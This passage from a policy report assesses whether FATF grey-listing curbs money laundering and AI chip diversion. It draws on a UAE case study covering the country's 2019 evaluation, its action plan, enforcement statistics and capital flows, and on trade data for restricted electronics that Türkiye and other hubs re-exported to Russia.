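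American firms performed worst, with only nine of 1,722 asking for proper identification. When the email told them that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure, the share of emails that drew an offer that required no identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent, though more firms also failed to reply. Firms evidently worry more about a tax authority that can punish them than about the FATF.

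The experiment shows that agents who knew about the rule often ignored it, but not what they would do if their country were listed. A stranger who mentions the FATF puts far less pressure on an agent than a government inspector who needs to satisfy the FATF, and many countries have tightened their rules since the experiment.

The differences between countries are more favourable to the FATF. Researchers found it three times as hard to get an untraceable company in a tax haven as in a rich country. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, reports a related experiment on 1,639 firms, in which those in OECD countries, most of them rich, complied less than those in developing ones. Several havens, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Panama, had been on the FATF's first, harsher list in 2000. Zimmerman's explanation is that firms comply best where governments regulate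 and audit them. Listing may have led some havens to regulate and audit firms, but they also had other reasons to repair their reputations, and the FATF did not list countries at random.

### Reforms made to get off the list

Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) argue in *Do Things Fall Apart?* that listing occasionally leads a country to reform superficially, just to get off the list. They call this a "stigma paradox". They also argue that the lists are biased against developing countries and that international institutions should give the lists less attention.

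Uganda passed a series of laws and regulations on money laundering and terrorism, left the list in November 2017 and was back on it in February 2020 (Maslen 2023, *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*). An evaluation had rated it non-compliant with 21 of the 40 Recommendations. About half of the roughly 50 countries that left the list between 2010 and 2018 had returned to it by 2025, by a count from the table of listings in Lagarda and Verastegui. The Philippines and Türkiye, the two countries whose reforms Morse used to illustrate her theory, both returned in 2021.

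The FATF began to rate effectiveness only in the evaluation round that followed its 2013 methodology, so many of the countries that returned to the list had left it under an easier test and then failed a harder one. Their return does not prove that the first reforms were a sham, but it means that countries with serious problems in practice had passed the earlier test.

Defenders of the process reply that the FATF now checks results as well as laws. GCSP's *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* says the FATF removes a country only after its government shows the political commitment and institutional capacity "to sustain implementation". Inspectors visit the country before it is removed. The Shonekan Centre's *Implications of Nigeria's Removal from the FATF Grey List* dates Nigeria's visit to August 2025. Nigeria's action plan required measurable changes, such as passing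 more financial intelligence to investigators and penalising companies that broke the ownership rules. The FATF also says its new round of assessments puts more weight on what governments achieve.

A country with no investigations or penalties would now find it difficult to leave the list. But inspectors see only a few days of a government's work, at a time the government chooses and when it has a strong incentive to impress them. They are also judging whether reforms have begun and seem likely to last. When South Africa left the list in 2025, its president said the laws were in place and "our focus must now be on improving and strengthening implementation", according to Vixio's *African Nations' Removal From FATF Grey List Offers Boost To Region*. He also called for faster investigations, prosecutions and convictions.

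There is even less evidence that the reforms reduce crime. Morse reports that countries with comprehensive laws on terrorist financing later have fewer and less deadly attacks, but she cautions that the laws may not be the cause. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* describes a regression in which terrorism was still increasing three years after a listing. Selection could explain that result, since countries with growing terrorism are more likely to be listed. Nobody has good data on how much money laundering takes place. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern pressure from financial markets and cannot show whether illicit activity fell.

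### How far the usual reforms reach chips

Maslen summarises a review of the action plans given to listed countries in sub-Saharan Africa. The plans concentrated on assessing risks, supervising banks and other professions, recording who owns companies, strengthening financial-intelligence units and the police, and freezing the assets of people under sanctions. These areas do not include export licences, customs inspection of goods or checks on end users. A plan for a trading hub might differ in emphasis, but the FATF would write it from the same standards.

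| Reform | Usual in FATF action plans? | Likely effect on chip diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise banks and company agents | Yes | Some, if they learn to question large server purchases |
| Verify company owners | Yes | Exposes front companies, once somebody investigates |
| Strengthen financial intelligence and the police | Yes | Helps to trace the real buyer's payments |
| Prosecute launderers and seize their profits | Yes | Strong, but only if the resale breaks a local law |
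| Freeze assets under UN sanctions | Yes | Very small, since most buyers are not on UN lists |
| Inspect servers at ports and in free zones | No | Can stop a shipment before it leaves |
| Check that servers stay with the stated user | No | Reveals diversion and discourages repeat sales |
| License re-exports of advanced chips | No | Makes unlicensed diversion a local offence |

The two sets of reforms overlap in identifying who is behind a purchase. A bank that checks its customers properly, a reliable ownership register and a capable financial-intelligence unit would all help an investigator who already suspected a server reseller. None of them would help a customs officer choose which crate to open or provide a legal reason to hold it. Some plans, such as Pakistan's, do involve customs officers, but in looking for smuggled cash.

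The effect of grey-listing on chip diversion depends on local licensing, because the FATF's laundering rules apply to the proceeds only where the diverter has broken a local law. Listing would therefore do more against diversion in Malaysia, which has a permit rule, than in a hub without one. The permit rule would have come from outside the FATF.

Grey-listing might even draw enforcement effort away from chip diversion. A listed government has to produce the results in its action plan by a deadline, and it usually has few skilled financial investigators. If the plan requires more laundering convictions, they will look for cases they can win quickly, and a server sale routed through three companies and two countries is a poor candidate. Stricter banks could also push diverters towards cryptocurrency or informal money transfers, a shift that Lagarda and Verastegui say their data would not capture.

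## The United Arab Emirates before, during and after its listing

The FATF put the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on its grey list on 4 March 2022 and removed it on 23 February 2024. According to the government's own figures, it now pursues money laundering far more actively than before 2019. Yet foreign investment reached new records while the country was listed. The threat of listing seems to have influenced the UAE, a rich hub, even though any financial harm was too small to see in its national statistics.

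### Good laws and weak results

Assessors from the FATF and its regional body for the Middle East and North Africa, MENAFATF, visited the United Arab Emirates from 1 to 18 July 2019. The country is unusually hard to supervise because it has seven emirates, two financial free zones with their own regulators, 29 commercial free zones and 39 company registries.

The FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the United Arab Emirates* (2020) rated the UAE's laws compliant or largely compliant with 34 of the 40 Recommendations and partially compliant with the other six. Only one of those six, on freezing terrorists' assets, was a core Recommendation, so the UAE was far from being listed for poor laws, but its effectiveness ratings were much worse.

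| Rating | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| Substantial | Investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing |
| Moderate | Understanding of risk; supervision; checks by banks and other firms; financial intelligence; confiscation; stopping terrorists from moving money |
| Low | International cooperation; company ownership; investigating and prosecuting money laundering; UN sanctions on proliferation |

The UAE received ten low or moderate ratings, four of them low, for what its authorities did in practice, and those ratings alone put it over the threshold for review.

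Between 2013 and 2018, police and prosecutors identified 282 money-laundering cases, which produced 50 prosecutions and 33 convictions, or five or six convictions a year in one of the world's busiest trading hubs. Dubai accounted for only 17 prosecutions in five years, which the assessors called particularly concerning. Most cases involved forgery and fraud, and the authorities rarely pursued professional launderers or gold dealers.

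Several of these weaknesses would help a chip diverter. A trader could hide behind a stand-in owner in whichever free zone checked least, and investigators made little use of customs data. Foreign governments complained that the UAE rarely answered their formal requests for evidence, or answered very late. The UAE said the requests often failed to meet its legal requirements. The assessors told the country to build up its customs intelligence, with a focus on cash, gold and precious stones, but did not mention electronics.

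### Two years under threat

The plenary adopted the evaluation in February 2020, and the FATF published it on 30 April. The Express Tribune's *UAE to be placed under FATF observation* (2020) reported that the country would have a year to improve. Alhosani's legal journal article, *UAE*, gives the observation period as 16 months. The FATF paused its reviews for four months at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which probably explains the difference.

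The UAE was grey-listed after clearly failing its evaluation, despite its powerful allies. The listing is useful evidence because it was reasonable at the time to expect the country to avoid it. An analyst at RUSI told Couvée (2020), in *Despite Reforms, UAE Remains a Hub for Illicit Foreign Cash*, that grey-listing was possible but unlikely because of the UAE's political and economic importance to the West.

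The UAE made many reforms before it was listed. In 2020 it required companies to register their real owners. In 2021 it set up an executive office to coordinate the work, and Dubai created a specialised money-laundering court. By the time it was listed, the UAE had largely or fully dealt with more than half of the evaluation's key recommendations, according to the FATF. It had a working system for applying UN sanctions without delay and had become significantly better at confiscating criminal money and cooperating with other countries.

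These reforms suggest that the threat of listing had a considerable effect by itself, although they were not enough to prevent the listing. A cabinet can create an office or order companies to file a form within months. Building a record of complex prosecutions takes longer, and most of the FATF's remaining demands were of that kind.

### The seven actions

The UAE accepted a seven-item action plan in 2022. The table lists each item with the problem the assessors found in 2019 and the improvement the FATF credited when it removed the country from the list.

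| Action required in 2022 | Problem found in 2019 | Improvement credited in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Send more requests for evidence to other countries | The UAE seldom asked for help with laundering cases | More outgoing requests |
| Build a shared understanding of risk in professions outside banking | Supervisors were new, and many firms barely knew the rules | Supervisors understood the risks better and imposed penalties |
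| Get more and better suspicious-transaction reports | Estate agents and gold dealers filed none | More reports from financial firms and other professions |
| Understand how criminals misuse companies | 39 registries applied different standards | Better understanding, with some measures to prevent misuse |
| Strengthen the financial-intelligence unit | The unit added little to investigations | More resources, and wider use of its intelligence |
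| Investigate and prosecute more kinds of laundering | There were 33 convictions in six years | More investigations and prosecutions |
| Identify and combat sanctions evasion | Firms barely understood their duties | Penalties for firms, and better understanding of UN sanctions evasion |

The first item concerns requests that the UAE sends abroad. The assessors had criticized its handling of incoming requests at least as strongly, but the plan contained no separate action on answering them. An American prosecutor seeking a Dubai company's bank records would have gained little directly from the UAE sending more requests.

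The last item became narrower between 2022 and 2024. The original plan referred to "sanctions evasion" without specifying whose sanctions, so it could have included American and European measures against Russia. The FATF's *Increased monitoring October 2023* (2023) and its removal statement both use the wording "UN sanctions evasion". The UAE could therefore complete the plan without acting against trade that other governments had banned but the UN had not, such as re-exports of Western goods to Russia or American chips to China. This is the clearest sign in the case that grey-listing does not by itself press a country to enforce export controls.

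The final assessment of prosecutions was also a little weaker than the original demand. The plan required effective cases against different types of money laundering, consistent with the country's risks. In October 2023 the FATF said that investigations and prosecutions had increased in line with those risks, but in February 2024 it said only that they had increased. The omission may just be careless drafting.

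The UAE did not report to the first plenary after its listing. The FATF's *High Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2022) states that the country "chose to defer reporting to focus on its efforts". Its laws kept improving, and in the FATF's *The United Arab Emirates' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2023), one of its 40 ratings was poor. In October 2023 the plenary found that the UAE had substantially completed its plan and authorised the final inspection. The inspection would take place before February, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE onsite visit confirmed during FATF Plenary in Paris* (2023).

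The listing lasted just under two years, but the whole process, from the assessors' visit to removal, took about four years and seven months.

### How much enforcement changed

Outside assessors supplied the figures for 2013 to 2018. Nearly all the later figures come from the UAE's own authorities, which have a strong incentive to make them look good. While the country was on the list, its anti-money-laundering office reported fines of about 76 million dirhams ($21 million) in 2022 and 249 million ($68 million) in 2023 up to the autumn. The FATF has confirmed that enforcement increased, but not by how much.

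The most detailed figures cover 2025. In June 2026 the state news agency published them in Emirates 24|7's *UAE records strong AML/CFT/CPF performance in 2025* (2026). Al Bayan's *الإمارات تعزز منظومة النزاهة المالية بمجهودات استثنائية خلال 2025* (2026) describes a fuller annual report that followed in September.

| Official UAE figures | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious-transaction reports | 63,000 | 80,000 |
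| Police money-laundering cases | 646 | 942 |
| Domestic confiscations, dirhams | about 4.0 billion | 4.23 billion |
| Formal foreign requests for evidence | 492 | 516 |
| Foreign extradition requests | 446 | 559 |
| Companies with no ownership information | 4,038 | 336 |

Supervisors also fined financial firms and cryptocurrency companies 384 million dirhams in 2025, and other professions 160 million. The total, about $148 million, is roughly seven times the 2022 figure if both totals cover the same kinds of penalty. In 2019 the assessors were alarmed that most Emirati supervisors did not see the point of fines, so the supervisors' attitude seems to have changed.

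The rise in laundering cases is even larger. The earlier total of 282 cases over six years averages 47 a year, so 942 would be a twentyfold increase. The government may now define cases more broadly, but that is unlikely to explain most of the increase. However, neither the 942 police cases nor the 813 investigations that prosecutors recorded in 2025 are convictions, and it is unclear how many of these suspects courts will convict.

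The 4.23 billion dirhams confiscated in 2025 is not in itself evidence of reform, because the assessors had already described the UAE's confiscations as large in 2020. They criticised the country for not consistently confiscating the proceeds of crimes committed abroad when foreign governments asked it to. What Al Bayan calls foreign confiscations came to 28.3 million dirhams in 2025, less than 1 per cent of the total.

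The data on company ownership have a similar limitation. By June 2025, 99.97 per cent of companies had given the authorities the name of an owner, which would greatly help an investigator if the names were right. But the figure would be just as high if companies had named relatives or office managers in place of the real owners. The government carried out 239,000 inspections linked to ownership rules, so officials are presumably checking the names, but an outside assessor would have to determine how well.

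Some official figures also conflict. The June release gives the number of suspicious-transaction reports as both 80,000 and 66,000. It also says banks filed 82.2 per cent of the 80,000, or almost exactly 66,000, so the smaller figure may cover only banks. If so, the banks' share has hardly fallen from the 85 per cent assessors found in 2019, even though the FATF credited estate agents, gold dealers and other professions with filing more. Officials put the amount returned to victims at 750 million dirhams in June but 556.6 million in September.

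The figures on help for foreign investigators matter most for chips. The UAE received 516 formal requests for evidence in 2025 and carried out 45 of them, according to Al Bayan. Another 309 were at the stage of exchanging further information, and 145 were with the courts. Complicated requests can take more than a year and some arrive incomplete, so these figures don't mean that the UAE refused the rest. Still, an American request about a server reseller would probably join a long queue.

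The UAE also granted some extradition requests and refused others while it was listed. In 2023 a Dubai court refused to send two of the Gupta brothers to South Africa, where they faced fraud and money-laundering charges. In December of that year the UAE extradited Sanjay Shah, a British financier, to Denmark, which later convicted him of a large tax fraud. The Gupta decision seriously disappointed South Africa, but within months the FATF began the process of removing the UAE from the grey list.

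### The money that kept arriving

If grey-listing had affected the UAE as much as the studies suggest it affects an average emerging economy, capital inflows should have dropped around March 2022. The country's GDP that year was about $507 billion, or $127 billion a quarter. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimates of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of GDP would mean a loss of $1.6 billion to $3.3 billion a quarter, and the IMF's 7.6 per cent would mean $9.6 billion.

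The annual figures below do not show this. They come from the UN trade body UNCTAD, the UAE central bank, the Dubai Land Department and the terms of the federal government's bond sales. The last row gives the oil price for comparison.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign direct investment, $ billion | 20.7 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Bank deposits at year end, trillion dirhams | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
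| Dubai property transactions, billion dirhams | 300 | 528 | 634 | 761 |
| Ten-year government dollar bonds, percentage points above US Treasuries | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average price of Brent crude, $ a barrel | 71 | 101 | 82 | 81 |

Only borrowing costs moved in the direction expected after a listing. In mid-2022 the premium the government paid over US borrowing rates was 0.3 percentage points higher than it had been the previous autumn. On the $1.75 billion of ten-year bonds the government sold, the difference comes to about $5 million a year. The listing may not have caused the increase, because the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly at the time and investors were charging most emerging economies more. By September 2023, with the UAE still on the list, the premium was lower than before the listing.

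Government bonds are also a poor test of the listing's effects, because a state with Abu Dhabi's oil wealth can pay its debts whether or not it is listed. Bond prices would not show whether small firms' foreign payments took longer or cost more, or how many people banks hired to answer questions from New York and Frankfurt.

### Oil, Russians and a missing comparison

The boom doesn't prove that the listing was harmless. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, just over a week before the listing, drove up the oil price. Oil income increased government deposits and made the whole country look like a better investment. Dubai had also reopened early after the pandemic, and new long-term visas were attracting wealthy foreigners.

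Russians brought money too, since the UAE imposed no sanctions on Russia and Europe was closing to them. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated that they bought about $6 billion of property in Dubai after the invasion of Ukraine. That is roughly 2 per cent of the official total for property transactions in 2022 and 2023. The total includes mortgages, so the Russian share of purchases was higher, but Russians still cannot have caused most of the property boom. The amount they deposited in banks is much less certain.

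Russian money is an awkward rival explanation, because a hub's openness to such money is among the things the FATF is supposed to worry about. A hub that does few checks on its customers loses some cautious ones when the FATF lists it, but may attract others who want to avoid checks. The UAE could have lost billions from cautious customers without the totals falling. Chip diversion could work the same way, because a hub that tolerates it gains fees, rents and trade that partly offset any harm to its reputation.

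Even a large effect could be hidden in these numbers. Kida and Paetzold estimated a fall in foreign direct investment alone of 3 per cent of quarterly GDP. Over a full year, that would be about $15 billion for the UAE, so without the listing it would have received around $38 billion in 2022 instead of $22.7 billion. That seems far-fetched after $20.7 billion in 2021, although the country attracted more than $38 billion in 2024. Lagarda and Verastegui's smaller estimate would be almost impossible to see in annual totals that were growing this fast.

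Comparing the UAE with Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which the FATF did not list, could remove much of the effect of oil prices. It would not remove the effects of the Russian money or Dubai's property boom, because neither neighbour had either on a similar scale. No other country resembles the UAE closely enough to show what would have happened to it without the listing.

The same problem affects the claim that the listing caused the reforms. The government made money laundering a priority in 2018, a year before the assessors came, and passed a new law that autumn. It may have been preparing for the evaluation, in which case the FATF still deserves some credit. It may also have wanted to become a more respectable financial centre regardless. Later enforcement matches the action plan closely enough that the FATF probably influenced at least which reforms the government chose and how quickly it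 made them. But evidence from one country can't show how many of the 942 cases the police would have opened anyway.

The absence of visible financial damage does count against the simplest version of market enforcement, in which banks withdraw and the government then gives in. Emirati officials worked hard to leave the list while large sums were entering the country. They may have feared losses that never came, or heard from their banks about problems that national totals conceal. Reputation was probably also a motive. The government's current strategy against money laundering lists "reputation and positioning" among its 11 objectives, and the government scored itself 79 per cent on that objective in 2025. A government that cares about its country's standing as a hub may respond to a threat even if the economic studies suggest it could ignore one.

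### The dispute over the exit

The UAE's removal from the grey list was a diplomatic success as well as a technical one, and some people thought it came too soon. The UAE's effort was very visible because its foreign minister chairs the committee overseeing the work. The foreign ministry also announced each step in Paris as good news.

Opinions differ on whether politics decided the result. WealthBriefingAsia inferred that Emirati banks' closer scrutiny of Russian companies had helped persuade the FATF, but offered no evidence from inside the plenary. If that is right, the United States and Europe may have used the listing to get help with sanctions that the written plan did not require. A hub's diplomats could reach a similar understanding about chips that no FATF document mentions. This understanding would be hard to enforce, because the FATF could not keep the country on the list for breaking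 a promise outside its standards.

GRIP's *UAE removed from FATF money laundering, terrorism financing watchlist* reported that anti-corruption groups criticised the decision. In May 2024, less than three months after the removal, journalists in dozens of countries published leaked records of property in Dubai, whose owners included convicted criminals and people under sanctions. The records dated mainly from 2020 and 2022, so they are better evidence of how bad the problem had been than of what the action plan achieved. But some owners still held their properties when the records were published, and the plan had not required the UAE to find and confiscate them.

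The FATF judged whether the UAE had completed seven actions and seemed likely to sustain its progress. Its critics were partly judging something else, which was whether criminals could still hide money in Dubai. That can remain possible after a country completes its plan.

The strongest official resistance to the UAE's removal came from the European Union, which still treated the country as high-risk when the FATF delisted it (The Express Tribune, 2024). The European Commission had added the UAE to its own list in December 2022, effective March 2023, about a year after the FATF listed it. In March 2024 the Commission proposed following the FATF again by removing the country. The European Parliament, which can reject such a proposal but cannot amend it, rejected it in April. Members argued that the UAE and other countries due for removal were not doing enough against money laundering and the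 evasion of sanctions on Russia.

The Commission tried again in June 2025, just after the EU and the UAE had opened negotiations on a free-trade agreement. This time Parliament did not block the change, and it took effect that August. European banks therefore had to apply extra checks to the UAE for almost 18 months after it left the grey list. Foreign direct investment in the UAE rose by nearly half in 2024, during that period, so the European list did no more visible damage than the FATF's.

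The European Parliament was willing to consider the evasion of sanctions that the UN never adopted, which the FATF had left out. In principle, the EU list could serve a government worried about export controls better than the grey list. But the United States has no vote on the EU list, and the Commission gave way once it had a trade agreement to negotiate.

### The evaluation due in 2027

The FATF is now evaluating the UAE again, jointly with MENAFATF. The FATF's *Global Assessment Calendar* gives June 2026 as the possible time for the assessors' visit and February 2027 for the plenary debate. Ministers reviewed their preparations by video conference at the beginning of June, according to Emirates 24|7's *Abdullah bin Zayed chairs meeting on anti-money laundering, countering financing of terrorism* (2026). The last report came out about two months after the plenary adopted it, so on the same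 schedule the new one would appear in April 2027.

The assessment will be the first full outside test of whether the reforms lasted. Assessors will look at results across all 11 outcomes, including those the action plan barely covered, such as how well the UAE responds to foreign requests. They can also find out what the official figures don't show, such as how many laundering cases end in conviction and whether the ownership registers name the true owners. A new money-laundering law, passed in 2025, will help the UAE's ratings for technical compliance but may be too recent to have changed much in practice.

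The UAE has prepared carefully. In 2025 its officials held 15 meetings with experts from FATF members. It also held the presidency of MENAFATF in 2026, according to Middle East Events' *43rd MENAFATF Plenary Meeting Concludes In Abu Dhabi* (2026). The president, Hamid Saif AlZaabi, is also secretary-general of the UAE's national anti-money-laundering committee, so one official was leading both the country's preparations and one of the two bodies evaluating it. Bahrain takes over before the February debate, and the FATF's involvement limits how far MENAFATF could favour its own president. Still, the arrangement is unlikely to reassure critics of the 2024 exit.

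To avoid crossing the threshold it crossed in 2020, the UAE must either raise at least two of its ten weaker ratings to substantial or have no more than one low rating. That looks achievable given the changes since 2019. If it failed, it would normally get another 12 months of observation, so the FATF would be very unlikely to list it again before 2028.

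## Trade records: goods for Russia that passed through grey-listed hubs

Türkiye and the UAE became major suppliers of restricted electronics to Russia while they were on the grey list. Türkiye's recorded exports of these goods fell by more than four-fifths, but only after December 2023, when the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that handled such trade. The two cases are the closest available test of whether grey-listing restrains the re-export of controlled technology, and they suggest that the effect is weak at best.

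After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan drew up a list of "common high priority" items, the foreign goods that Russian weapons makers most need. The list now covers 50 customs codes. The top tier consists of integrated circuits, and lower tiers include network equipment, computer processing units, bearings and machine tools.

A Turkish or Emirati trader who resold these goods was in much the same position as a chip diverter, since the controls were foreign and local law mostly did not restrict the resale. But the deals were smaller. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia's purchases in 2023 came in more than a million transactions, worth less than $12,500 on average. A bank is more likely to notice the larger payment for a rack of AI servers.

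### Shipments from listed and unlisted hubs

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, but researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics obtained records of individual imports up to the end of 2023. The table shows the last place high-priority goods left from on their way to Russia. The dollar figures are the percentages given by Hilgenstock and colleagues multiplied by total imports, which were $13.2 billion in 2021 and $12.5 billion in 2023.

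| Last shipped from | On the grey list | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | October 2021 to June 2024 | 0.2% ($26 million) | 5.7% ($710 million) |
| UAE | March 2022 to February 2024 | 0.4% ($53 million) | 4.2% ($520 million) |
| Hong Kong | No | 14.4% ($1.9 billion) | 19.3% ($2.4 billion) |
| Mainland China | No | 27.2% ($3.6 billion) | 56.3% ($7.0 billion) |

Direct shipments from countries with export controls against Russia fell from half of the total to 5.7 per cent, and the two grey-listed hubs took over part of that trade. Their combined shipments grew by more than $1.1 billion, over twice Hong Kong's increase.

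This doesn't mean that grey-listing attracted the trade, since both hubs started from almost nothing, had good transport links to Russia and refused to join the sanctions. The figures might have been even higher without the listing, but any effect it had in holding the trade back was very weak. The UAE's exports of electronic parts to Russia grew more than sevenfold in 2022 to almost $283 million, according to the World Trade Institute, and its microchip deliveries grew fifteenfold, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The UAE was on the list for the last ten months of that year.

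Hong Kong mattered more than Türkiye or the UAE for semiconductors. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) traced parts from more than 250 companies whose products had been found in Russian weapons. Semiconductors made up about half of this trade by value. Between January and October 2023, Hong Kong shipped 43 per cent of the parts and mainland China 34 per cent, while Türkiye and the UAE shipped far less. Hong Kong was already one of the world's main re-exporters of chips before the war, so its larger share doesn't necessarily show that the grey list kept chip traders out of Dubai and Istanbul.

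Trade also surged through Russia's smaller neighbours, none of which was on the grey list in these years. Western exports to Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply as soon as the controls on Russia began. From 2021 to 2025, Russia's trade in all goods grew by 445 per cent with Armenia and 284 per cent with Kyrgyzstan, according to the Free Russia Foundation (2025).

It is uncertain how much of this was high-priority goods. Russian records show that Kyrgyz companies sold Russia $98 million of them in the first ten months of 2023, compared with $604 million for Turkish companies and $293 million for Emirati ones. But the records leave out some trade within the customs union that Russia shares with Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) later found little evidence that Western goods once bound for Russia were moving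 through that union on a large scale. The main exception was network equipment sent through Kazakhstan.

### Türkiye month by month

The FATF grey-listed Türkiye in October 2021, four months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The action plan covered supervision, unlicensed money transfers, complex laundering cases and terrorist financing. It did not require Türkiye to enforce export controls, and neither did the UAE's plan, which the FATF came to treat as covering only UN sanctions. When the FATF removed Türkiye from the list in June 2024, its remaining advice was about how the government supervised non-profit organisations, as The Asset reported.

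Türkiye publishes its exports by product, so the trade can be compared with these dates. The monthly figures below come from Militarnyi's *Turkey Restricts Export of Key Military-Related Products to Russia* and the Financial Times report *Turkey blocks exports of military-linked goods to Russia after US warning* (Samson, Seddon and Cook, 2024).

| Month | High-priority exports to Russia, $ million | Events |
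|---|---|---|
| Start of the war, early 2022 | about 3 | Türkiye has been on the grey list for four months |
| December 2022 | 37.6 | It has been on the list for 14 months |
| Late 2023 | 26.5 | The United States is about to threaten foreign banks |
| July 2024 | 4.5 | Türkiye left the list the month before |
| August 2024 | 4.1 | A US official visits with a warning |

Türkiye's exports of high-priority goods to Russia grew about twelvefold during its first 14 months on the list, when its government had a strong incentive to appear cooperative. The fall over the following year is less meaningful because it is measured from December 2022, when Russia's imports of these goods from all countries were unusually high. They reached $1.64 billion that month and dropped to $1.04 billion in January.

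In March 2023, under Western pressure, Türkiye stopped the transit of sanctioned goods through its territory to Russia. Export statistics usually leave out goods in transit, so they would miss most of the ban's direct effect, but they show that traders could still import goods into Türkiye and resell them abroad. In the first nine months of 2023, Türkiye exported $158 million of high-priority goods to Russia and five other former Soviet countries, three times as much as a year earlier, according to GZERO Media.

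The clear drop in exports came after the US order of December 2023. By July 2024, exports were 83 per cent lower than just before the order. Most of that drop had probably happened before Türkiye left the grey list at the end of June, and exports did not recover afterwards.

In August 2024 a senior US export-control official travelled to Türkiye and warned of "consequences" if the remaining trade continued, according to The Moscow Times' *Turkey Quietly Blocks Military-Linked Goods Exports* (2024). By October Türkiye had changed its electronic customs system so that exporters could no longer send high-priority American-origin goods to Russia. It had already blocked similar goods from the EU. The government did not announce the change, and Samson and colleagues attribute its silence to political sensitivity. A hub could block AI servers in the same way within weeks, but no FATF standard would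 require it to.

### How banks reacted to the December 2023 order

On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed an order allowing the US Treasury to punish any foreign bank that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The Treasury could close the bank's correspondent accounts in the United States or freeze its property there. It had a list of about 1,200 Russian people and organisations that supported the industry, and foreign banks could still serve Russians who were not on it (Koning, 2024).

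Grey-listing leaves foreign banks to judge the risk for themselves, whereas the order specified which clients a bank in Istanbul should drop and what it would lose if it kept them.

Turkish banks reacted within two months. On 19 February 2024, *Turkish-Russian trade cools amid fresh US sanctions threat* (Reuters, 2024) cited seven sources who said the order had disrupted or slowed payments. Türkiye's total exports to Russia that month were $670 million, a third lower than a year earlier (Hayatsever, *Turkey's Feb exports to Russia down 34% from year earlier*, 2024). Over the first half of the year, they fell by 28.3 per cent (Ukrainska Pravda, *Türkiye's exports to Russia have fallen by almost 30%*, 2024). Exports of high-priority goods fell much more, so banks or exporters seem to have singled them out. But the order also hurt ordinary trade by complicating payments for goods it did not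 target.

The largest banks in the UAE, including First Abu Dhabi Bank and Emirates NBD, had largely cut their Russian ties earlier, in September 2023, after the United States sanctioned Ak Bars Bank, the main channel for payments between Russia and the UAE. This account, in 1lurer's *UAE started closing bank accounts of Russians* (2024), comes from unnamed businessmen who spoke to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Traders then sent payments through a bank in Hong Kong until it also withdrew in February 2024, and some switched to cryptocurrency, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *UAE banks limit business with Russia and begin closing accounts* (2024).

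US officials kept up the pressure with visits and with sanctions on Emirati trading firms. By March 2024 Emirates NBD had shut its department for Russian clients and closed many accounts holding more than $5 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Greek newspaper To Vima. None of these reports includes a count of the payments that banks refused, and the UAE doesn't publish export data by product, so we don't know how far its shipments fell.

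India shows that a country's standing with the FATF had little to do with this trade. In a typical month of 2023, Russia bought between $1 million and $10 million of electronic components, navigation equipment and similar goods there. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) puts purchases at $69 million in June 2024. That month the FATF plenary adopted India's evaluation and praised the country's high level of technical compliance.

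In July the US deputy Treasury secretary reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association to warn its members about such trade. India's shipments still rose to $137 million in August, second only to China's, then fell to $7 million in September. India was not grey-listed and had no action plan to complete. Risinger and colleagues add that US warnings to Central Asian countries led to similar changes in behaviour.

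In Kazakhstan, the EU relied more on repeated visits. Its sanctions envoy went there in April and November 2023 and again in June 2024, when he praised a progressive decline in re-exports, according to The Astana Times' *EU Sanctions Envoy Hails Kazakhstan's Efforts in Reducing Re-exports to Russia*. That decline is hard to check because Kazakhstan has not reported detailed export data since February 2024.

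China reacted much less. Some of its state banks restricted financing for Russian clients, but in July 2024 it still exported $377 million of high-priority goods to Russia, more than 80 times as much as Türkiye. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid Chinese sellers, which would probably have increased if payments had become much harder. China now accounts for about three-quarters of reported supply.

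The United States has been reluctant to carry out its threat against banks in its largest trading partners. Edward Fishman, a former Treasury official, asked in the Deccan Herald, "do you really want to strain your relationship with the UAE or China?" Such threats seem to work best on countries that need the American financial system more than the United States needs them.

### Did the grey list prepare the banks?

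Grey-listing may still have helped in a way that the timing of these falls doesn't show. Hilgenstock and colleagues argue that evading export controls is much like laundering money, since both depend on chains of intermediaries, hidden owners and countries with lax rules. Banks already have staff and software for detecting such schemes. An action plan may have pushed Emirati and Turkish banks to find out who their customers really were, which would have let them act quickly once Washington told them whom to avoid.

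Some of the dates fit this argument. The UAE's big banks cut Russian ties while the country was still on the list, three months before the US order. In March 2023 its central bank also cancelled the licence of Russia's MTS Bank, citing "sanctions risks", according to Central Banking's *UAE revokes licence for Russia's MTS Bank*. Türkiye's exports fell during its last six months on the list, when its government was trying to satisfy the FATF. The controls also lasted after the UAE's removal from the list. Six months later, in August 2024, its banks were rejecting payments from Russian companies for Chinese electronics, according to The New Arab's *UAE banks 'rejecting Russian payments for China goods'* (2024).

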